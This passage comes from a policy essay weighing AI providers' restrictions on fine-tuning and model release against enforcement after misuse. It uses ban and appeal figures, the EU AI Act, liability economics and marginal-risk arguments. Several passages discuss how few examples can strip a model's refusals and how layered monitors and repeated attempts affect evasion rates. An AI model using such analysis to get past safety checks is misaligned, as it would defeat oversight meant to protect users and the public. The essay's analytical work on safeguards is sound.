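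In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model they tried. The same file had worked on GPT-3.5. OpenAI said the file might contain too many examples that broke its usage policies, or might be an attempt to create a model that would break them. OpenAI did not say which applied, and the developer could not work out what to fix.

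The developer had also run the file through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing even though a score of just 0.001 would have counted as a flag. This is limited evidence that the file was harmless, because the same tool found nothing in most of the attack datasets that Egler and colleagues used to test their auditor. The developer may have been wrong about the file, but had no way to find out.

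In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer whose data had previously passed OpenAI's tests learned that it might not be worth resubmitting a rejected job for a day or two. That delay is a small inconvenience for a hobbyist but a bigger problem for a company with a launch date.

These are individual reports. Outsiders cannot inspect the files, and three complaints say nothing about how often providers reject harmless data.

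A more precise error message would help honest customers, but also people who want to get a harmful file accepted. One compromise is to send the vague message automatically and have an employee explain the details to customers whose business the provider has checked. This would take staff time, but only for the customers who ask.

### What researchers and small firms lose

When a provider withdraws fine-tuning, it prevents some misuse but also some scrutiny. Outside researchers, including Qi and colleagues, found several weaknesses in fine-tuning services by using them. After January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start such an experiment on OpenAI's platform. Researchers can move to open models, but results from a small version of Llama may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

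Enforcement can deter researchers too, because testing a safeguard looks much like attacking it. Klyman cites a study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that none of seven major developers with usage policies had a comprehensive exemption for research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a commitment not to punish good-faith safety testing. Those findings date from 2024, and some companies may have changed their rules since. This effect is hard to measure because it consists largely of research that was never done.

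Small firms have less room to negotiate. Microsoft's invitation-only access to reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 suits a bank better than a three-person start-up. Klyman points out that a company in a restricted industry might get permission through a private contract. The published rule would then prohibit a use that the developer allows for some customers.

### How many bans are mistakes?

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the number of appeals and the number of bans it overturns. The table combines its latest figures with those in Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

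| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a sensational article from a Chinese technology outlet, uses the last row to argue that appealing is almost pointless. But a low success rate could also mean that most people who appealed had broken the rules. The rise from 3.3% to 10.6% could mean either that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them.

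The figures are consistent with a wide range of error rates. The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026. If people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who won their appeals, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than someone running a thousand fake accounts. But some innocent people give up, and reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal.

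An independent review of a random sample of bans would answer the question much better. If reviewers found that 5% of 1,000 bans were mistakes, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. They would need to sort the bans by reason, because Anthropic's total includes people banned for using Claude from countries the company does not serve. Such a ban can be correct under the company's rules even if the person did nothing harmful.

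Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) adds information about detection and user reports, but it covers only certain features of Claude.ai, so a developer can learn little from it about how often Anthropic wrongly bans API customers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) explains how to appeal but gives no figures for appeals or mistakes.

### What an appeal is worth

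OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service and promises to reverse its action if an appeal succeeds. It says it "may" tell users the details and reasons for a decision, but doesn't commit to doing so. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned Claude users can log in to fill out an appeal form. Users whose personal accounts were banned for breaking the usage policy can also export their data, so they need not lose their work.

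These routes come with few guarantees. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic does not promise a warning, an appeal or time to correct a problem in its API usage policy. It also finds that OpenAI's policy mentions appeals but gives no deadline or criteria for deciding them.

Some developers describe appeals that gave them nothing to respond to. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI closed an API organization on March 30, 2026, without naming the violation. OpenAI rejected the appeal within a day and said it would consider no others. The developer in *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, who used the API to write scripts for short videos, had an appeal rejected within seconds and concluded that no person had read it. Both accounts are one-sided and may leave something out. But if OpenAI did not name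 the violation, even an innocent developer could only guess what evidence to send.

OpenAI has admitted closing some accounts by mistake. A reply in *Account Deactivated* attributed the closures to a known issue and asked affected users to open a support ticket. A user in another *Account Deactivated* thread reported winning an appeal and being told that the closure was an error, but still had no access when OpenAI wrote again on July 11, 2026. Overturning a ban therefore doesn't always end the harm, and a published count of successful appeals would be more informative if it included how long users waited to regain access.

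### When one person's conduct affects a whole business

If a business does not use OpenAI's optional safety identifiers, one user's conduct can count against the whole account. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a developer in the United Kingdom suspected that OpenAI had closed their account because some of the app's users were in restricted countries. The developer had not limited use by location, and offered to do so only after losing access. The developer's $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription, bought that month, also stopped working.

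Fine-tuning creates a further risk, because the customer's own model may produce violations. The developer in *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model* had filtered the training data and users' messages, but 1% to 2% of the model's answers were still abusive. The developer filtered those too, so users should not have seen them, and asked whether they could still endanger the account. Another forum member replied that checking both inputs and outputs in good faith was enough, but that was not a promise from OpenAI. At 100,000 answers a day, the model would produce 1,000 to 2,000 violations daily, and a monitor that only counted them would make a careful developer look like a repeat offender.

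The damage from a mistake depends on how many people rely on the product. If a provider wrongly rejects the study company's training file, the company loses some time and its students never notice, but if it wrongly closes the account during exam season, 5,000 students lose their tutor. Restrictions can also cut off users if the provider applies them to products already in use, as OpenAI's coming shutdown of fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models will.

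### How much private activity each approach exposes

Scanning training data can expose very sensitive material, such as a hospital's notes, but the scan covers a fixed file that the customer chose to upload. Monitoring covers everything users type after launch. Many of those users have no contract with the model's provider and may not know which company it is.

OpenAI looks for violations using tools including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, and its staff may review what these tools flag. If the study company's 5,000 students each sent 20 messages a day and the monitor flagged 0.05% of them, staff could review 50 private messages a day. Most would probably be harmless, but they would be more likely than other messages to mention drugs, violence or self-harm, which are subjects a teenager may least want a stranger to read about.

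Klyman warns that enforcing a usage policy may require close monitoring, which could lead to privacy violations where data protection is weak. Providers can reduce this risk by having software do the first check, hiding names from reviewers and deleting records quickly. But if a provider deletes a conversation after 30 days and a banned user appeals on day 40, nobody can check whether the ban was justified. Keeping only the flagged passages until the appeal deadline would protect both privacy and appeals better than keeping everything or nothing.

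Identity checks shift some of the loss of privacy to the start. Anthropic began asking for identification in "a few use cases" in 2026, according to its help page as copied in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. OpenAI may close the accounts of users who do not complete a required identity or age check, and it gives customers in Italy 60 days for the age check. These checks could make it harder for banned users to return, but they require millions of people to hand over documents so that the provider can exclude a much smaller number.

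Open weights are the most private form of customization, since the developer sees none of the prompts.

### Should companies be writing these rules?

Critics of private rule-making can point to how much the rules now cover. Until November 12, 2026, Anthropic banned all use of Claude to target voters with personalized messages. It then dropped that ban, took journalism off its list of high-risk uses and prohibited networks of fake websites designed to influence search results and AI answers (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). A country would normally debate rules about campaigning and journalism in its legislature, and citizens could vote out the people who made them, but Anthropic's customers had no such vote.

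Companies also disagree about what to prohibit. When Klyman compared 30 developers in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited political campaigning, while Google and Meta did not. Eight of the 30 prohibited legal, medical or financial advice. A harmless project that one company allows could therefore get a user banned by another.

The company enforcing the rules also has money at stake. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's filing for a share offering. That gives Anthropic a reason to be lenient with violators who pay it a lot. It may also have a reason to be too strict with small customers, because investigating a $20 account costs more than losing it.

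The main reply is that a company answers for its own service. If a fake bank help desk runs on a provider's model, victims and regulators will ask why the provider allowed it, so it would be odd to deny the provider the right to stop serving it. A refused customer can also go to a competitor or an open model, whereas nobody can opt out of a criminal law. This reply is strong when customers have good alternatives, but weaker when only two or three companies offer a capable enough model and they all forbid the same thing.

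Government rules are not necessarily more careful than company rules. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Customers lost access until the government lifted the restrictions after a dispute that lasted weeks (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*). The government had more democratic standing than Anthropic, but its order affected many more innocent users than a typical ban.

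The right to set rules for a service does not include a right to apply them without explanation. A law could leave companies free to decide what they allow and still require them to name the rule a customer broke, provide a human review and publish their error rates. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign by users, similarly asks for a real review, a real reason and a way to regain access. These duties would cost providers money and would need an exception for cases where an explanation would reveal how to evade detection. They would make a company's mistakes easier to find and correct, though they would not settle whether it should regulate political speech.

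Governments have so far mostly regulated other parts of the process. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but does not require them to enforce those policies. China's 2023 rules do require providers to act against illegal use, with measures ranging from warnings to ending the service.

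### Whom the EU AI Act holds responsible for a modified model

The AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its **provider**, the person or organization that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. All providers must publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy, and most must document the model. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Meta is the provider of Llama, and the question is whether someone who fine-tunes Llama becomes a provider too.

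Usually not. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as summarized in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission uses computation as a rough test:

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original model

If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models.

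Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so for a model of fixed size, the modifier would have to train on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 5 trillion. If the study company trains on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, three times each, it uses 1.5 million tokens, less than one three-millionth of the threshold.

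The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends this high threshold because it lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. A modifier who crosses it has to document only the changes and the new training data. That is a sensible limit for honest firms, but computation is a poor measure of danger. Training on a handful of examples can remove a model's refusals, and even the much longer retraining that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore biology knowledge would fall far below the threshold.

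The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A regulator could argue that removing a powerful model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, even though doing so takes very little training. But that argument would contradict the Commission's own summary in the FAQ, which describes the threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

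The Act has a separate rule for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. Under Article 25, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, however much computation the change takes. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the original provider did not plan for it in its first assessment of the system. The original provider must tell the new one about known limitations where relevant.

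| What someone does | Likely position under the AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a tutor on 1,000 textbook answers | Not the provider of a new general-purpose model |
| Removes an open model's refusals with a few examples and publishes it | Probably the same, although the broader "significant change" test leaves room for argument |
| Retrains a model with more than a third of its original computation | Provider of the modified model, with documentation duties limited to the changes |
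| Substantially modifies a system that scores exams | Provider of a high-risk system, but duties such as declaring its accuracy start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| Offers an app designed to undress people in photos without their consent | Breaks a ban that took effect this month |

The last two rows reflect Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act. The EU published it on July 24, 2026, and it entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and added prohibitions (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Neither firm's summary lists a change to the rule for modified general-purpose models.

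The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

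These powers target providers, which leaves a gap when harm begins with a modification to a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the legal scholar Kontosis, who argues that the Act's focus on models leaves responsibility for harm after deployment largely unresolved. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act does not clearly define an AI model, so it can be unclear whether a modified version counts as a new model and who its provider is. Hosted fine-tuning makes these questions even harder to answer, because the customer chooses the data while the host runs the training and keeps the weights.

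## When is it better to restrict in advance than to enforce afterwards?

Legal scholars compared prevention with punishment long before AI companies faced the same choice. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when a society should set safety rules in advance and when it should make people pay for the harm they cause. His answer depended on who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm, whether they could escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to administer.

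Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes intervening before an act, after the act, and after harm. A provider faces a similar choice of timing, although it is not a government and closing an account is not a lawsuit. Upstream restrictions come before the act, while downstream enforcement can come after the act, if a monitor detects someone drafting scam messages, or after the harm, if a victim complains.

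### Who knows more about the risk

The less the authorities know about a danger compared with the people creating it, the stronger the case for waiting until harm occurs, because harm is evidence that an act was dangerous. Shavell suggests that if the police can't tell which gun owners will threaten someone, it may be better to punish the threats than to stop everyone from carrying a gun. If the authorities know more than the people creating the danger, for example that an insecticide causes cancer, they should act early.

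On a hosted service, the choice depends partly on whether the provider or the customer knows more about the risk. A real bank's assistant and the fake bank help desk may look identical at sign-up, and only the customer knows which one it is building. That favors letting both build and watching what they do. But the provider probably knows better than the study company that training on harmless textbook answers can weaken a model's refusals, so the provider should test the tutor before students use it.

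A developer learns much less by waiting when a model's weights are open, so its tests before release, though imperfect, are the best information it will have while it can still withhold the weights.

Legal scholars disagree about how well liability handles the risks of AI. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, argues that liability works even when people disagree about the size of a risk, whereas a system of approvals requires regulators to decide in advance which risks are acceptable. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A usage policy could have the same effect on customers, because a company that fears losing its account has a reason not to report that its fine-tuned model has started to misbehave.

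### Whether the wrongdoer can pay, and whether anyone can find them

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they can't fully pay for the harm a court holds them responsible for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that this can be true of companies as well as individuals. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how it weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone who faces only the threat of a lawsuit will choose the level of precaution that minimizes

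cost of precautions + chance of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose an accident would do 1,000 units of harm, the person responsible has assets of 200, and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%. Their expected payment after an accident is 100, so they will be only as careful as if it did a tenth as much harm.

On a hosted service, the closest equivalent to assets is what a customer would lose if it lost its account. The study company would lose its whole product, but someone with a stolen API key would lose almost nothing.

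Acting before harm occurs can help when people have little to lose. In an example from Shavell, an act brings a gain of 50 but has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. A penalty that applies only after harm deters people with assets of at least 500, because 10% of 500 is 50. A penalty that is certain to follow the act itself deters anyone with at least 50. A provider that punishes violations as they happen can therefore deter customers who have much less to lose, if it catches them. If it caught only half of violations, customers would need at least 100 to lose.

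With open weights, the developer would have to sue someone who may be anonymous and unable to pay. *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, an online essay, proposes making the supplier pay when a product lets someone do damage far beyond their own wealth. That would give developers a strong reason to restrict models before publishing them, but even a large company couldn't pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

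Shavell favors prevention when wrongdoers are hard to catch. A fence may be the best way to protect a reservoir if nobody can tell who is polluting it. Withholding a model's weights works similarly, but it achieves much less if people can download an equally capable model elsewhere.

### What each approach costs to administer

Prevention may also be cheaper, as when a fence costs less than guards, but it isn't always. Shavell's counterexample is putting a police officer in every car to stop bad driving, which would cost far more than using fines.

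OpenAI's early practice of reviewing every GPT-3 application had a similar problem, since the work grew with the number of honest customers. Software can now scan training files and monitor messages cheaply, and the expensive part of enforcement is having people investigate flagged accounts and hear appeals. Withholding a model instead of releasing its weights takes the developer little administrative work, but it mostly hurts people who would have used the model well. Once the weights are released, taking violators to court is expensive in each case and may not remove a single copy.

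Another drawback of rules set in advance is that they can fit individuals poorly. In Shavell's formal model, the regulator can't tell individuals apart, so it sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for people who pose little risk and too lenient for those who pose a lot. Regulation alone is best if wrongdoers have very little to lose or are very unlikely to face a lawsuit. If liability still gives people a reasonable incentive to be careful, it is better to use both regulation and liability and relax the standard.

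### A simple model of the choice

These considerations can conflict, and a few numbers help show which matter most. Let *H* be the expected harm from misuse if the provider does nothing, and *V* the value of legitimate customization.

- Restriction stops a share *s* of misuse and blocks a share *f* of legitimate use.
- Enforcement catches a share *p* of misuse, after a share *d* of its harm has already happened. It costs *K*, including the cost of mistaken bans.
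- A share *r* of the misuse that either approach stops moves elsewhere and does the same harm there.

The net benefits are then

restriction: *H*(1 − *r*)*s* − *fV*

enforcement: *H*(1 − *r*)*p*(1 − *d*) − *K*

Restriction is better when

*H*(1 − *r*)[*s* − *p*(1 − *d*)] > *fV* − *K*

An example with invented numbers shows how displacement can change which approach is better. Take *H* = 100, *s* = 0.6, *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4. Before displacement, restriction prevents 60 units of harm and enforcement prevents 30. After displacement, the left side is 21 if *r* is 0.3 but only 3 if *r* is 0.9. If legitimate customization is worth 200, restriction blocks a tenth of it, and enforcement costs 8, the right side is 12. Restriction is therefore better when *r* is 0.3 but not when it is 0.9.

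| Share that moves elsewhere (*r*) | Net benefit of restriction | Net benefit of enforcement | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 | 13 | Restriction |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 0.7 | −2 | 1 | Enforcement |
| 0.9 | −14 | −5 | Neither |

At *r* = 0.9 the inequality favors enforcement, but only because enforcement wastes less. Neither approach prevents enough harm to be worthwhile. There is too little evidence on displacement after OpenAI's closure to place a real provider in this table.

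How quickly the provider acts also matters. If it acted after a tenth of the harm had occurred instead of four-tenths, the left side at *r* = 0.3 would fall from 21 to 10.5, and enforcement would become the better choice.

For private copies of open weights, the developer's *p* is close to zero, so the alternative to restriction is, in practice, doing nothing. Withholding the weights stops all misuse of them, but also every legitimate use that requires them. If that legitimate use is worth 30, withholding is worthwhile only if 100(1 − *r*) is more than 30, so *r* must be below 0.7.

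### What the model leaves out

In the model, a 1% chance of 10,000 units of harm counts the same as a certain loss of 100. Many people would not weigh them equally, especially if the larger harm is irreversible, like a death, rather than a fraud loss that a bank can refund. Some disasters also happen too quickly for enforcement to interrupt them, in which case *d* is close to 1. With *d* = 1 and *r* = 0.3, the left side doubles to 42. The provider also has reason to be more cautious about publishing weights than the averages alone would justify, because it can't take them back, whereas it can reopen a fine-tuning service it closed too hastily.

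Deterrence strengthens the case for enforcement. The model counts only the harm that a provider interrupts, but the threat of a ban may also stop some people from trying. If that threat deterred a fifth of misuse, and enforcement worked as before on the rest, enforcement would prevent 44% of the harm instead of 30%. The left side at *r* = 0.3 would then fall to 11.2, just below the 12 needed to favor restriction.

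The two approaches may also differ in how much misuse they push elsewhere. Someone refused access has to go elsewhere, while a banned user may first waste time on new accounts. If 60% of the misuse stopped by restriction moved elsewhere, compared with 30% of the misuse stopped by enforcement, restriction would prevent 24 units of harm and enforcement 21. That difference would be too small to justify restriction's greater drawbacks.

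*H* is probably the hardest number to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert advice to estimate the risk without language models, then calculates how much the models add. This should work better for fraud, which has a long record, than for an attack that has never happened. LawAI points out that catastrophic risks are difficult to estimate whether the law acts before or after harm.

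The model also puts no price on losses of fairness and privacy, such as a ban without an explanation.

### Should marginal risk decide whether to release a model?

The term *H*(1 − *r*) in the model is an estimate of **marginal risk**, the harm that a model adds beyond what people could do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

If people would do 100 units of harm with a model, and 90 units with other tools if the model didn't exist, the model's marginal risk is 10 units. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), comparing them with closed models and older technology such as web search. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk.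 Without that comparison, a model that explains something dangerous can look alarming even if a search engine would have given the same explanation.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers marginal risk usually the better measure for dangers that AI worsens rather than creates, such as cyberattacks. It adds that the increase in risk should be measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

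Much of the dispute is about which baseline to measure risk against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the total risk by 5%. Each model looks almost harmless compared with its predecessor, but after the tenth the risk is 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). This increase is visible only when models are compared with the world without modern AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use inconsistent baselines, so total risk could rise without anyone detecting it.

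Some companies go further and compare themselves with competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company justify deploying a model by citing its marginal risk relative to competitors. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models as a "moving target" that no outsider oversaw. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

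*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, accepts the idea of marginal risk in general but finds several problems with measuring it against competitors. A company can't easily measure a rival's abilities or safeguards, so it may wrongly conclude that lowering its own safeguards would do no harm. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, also grow with the number of users. Even if a rival's chatbot already gives dangerous advice, a company that weakens its own chatbot's safeguards exposes its users as well. And if several companies set their safeguards by comparison with competitors, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards at once.

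*Marginal Risk is BS*, a blog post, rejects marginal-risk reasoning on moral grounds. It argues that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused by another laboratory being equally careless. One reply partly defends marginal reasoning but also shows that a developer's marginal risk can be small when the total risk is high. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. The total risk is about 89%. Without the third developer it would be about 86%, so that developer's marginal risk is about three percentage points.

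The post also objects that marginal reasoning discourages cooperation, and the model above supports this. In the table, a developer that restricts alone when *r* is 0.9 loses 14 units. But *r* may be that high only because other developers offer similar models without restrictions. If they all restricted and *r* fell to 0.3, each restriction would gain 22 units. Each developer could be right that restricting alone is pointless, even though society would be better off if they all did it. Marginal risk is therefore a poor basis for a rule that every developer follows, although it is a good measure of what one release would change.

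*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against making open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still recommend comparing a model with existing tools and closed models, but want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. They also make the acceptable level of risk depend on how well a society can withstand the harm. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights and so has an interest in which releases are considered safe.

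A developer could require both that a model's marginal risk is small and that its total risk is below a fixed limit. It also has options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. For example, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### How layers of checks combine

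Restriction and enforcement are not exclusive, and a provider can use one to catch what the other misses. Suppose a data scan and a later monitor each miss 40% of harmful cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

or 16% of cases. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second check adds nothing, and the combined evasion rate is still 40%.

Real checks are likely to fall in between, because some cases are harder for every check. Suppose half the harmful jobs are crude and half are well hidden, and each check misses 10% of the crude ones and 70% of the hidden ones. Each still misses 40% overall, but together they miss 1% of the crude jobs and 49% of the hidden ones, or 25% of all harmful jobs. A provider should therefore test the second check on cases that got past the first. Egler and colleagues came close to this when they tested their auditor on attacks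 that basic moderation had missed.

Checks are more likely to fail independently if they cover different things, such as a customer's identity, the training data and the pattern of use. Two monitors built from the same base model may miss the same things. Kapoor and colleagues raise a related concern about many applications depending on one model, and compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that affected huge numbers of computers because so many used the same processors.

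Additional checks also create more false positives. If two checks each wrongly flag 5% of honest customers, independently, and either flag is enough to block a customer, the provider will block 9.75% of honest customers. Requiring both flags reduces this to 0.25% but raises the evasion rate to 64%. A provider could instead send customers with one flag to human review and block those with two.

Repeated attempts weaken any combination of checks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt has a 16% chance of evading both checks, someone who makes ten independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.84^10 ≈ 0.83). Limiting resubmissions may therefore achieve more than adding a third check.

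Later enforcement can also make a looser restriction worthwhile, as in Shavell's formal model. To the earlier example with *r* = 0.3, we can add a lighter alternative that stops 40% of misuse and blocks only 4% of legitimate use. We assume that enforcement works equally well on whatever gets past either restriction.

| Controls | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict restriction | 42 | 20 | 22 |
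| Light restriction | 28 | 8 | 20 |
| Enforcement | 21 | 8 | 13 |
| Strict restriction and enforcement | 50.4 | 28 | 22.4 |
| Light restriction and enforcement | 40.6 | 16 | 24.6 |

The strict restriction is slightly better than the light one if the provider doesn't monitor use. If it does, the light one is better, because enforcement catches some of the extra misuse and far fewer honest customers lose access.

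Enforcing afterwards is much less effective with open weights. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five safeguards: filtering the pretraining data, later safety training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before deployment. A hosted service can use all five, but a developer loses monitoring and access control when it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues note that a repaired version of the model helps only if the people using the old one choose to switch.
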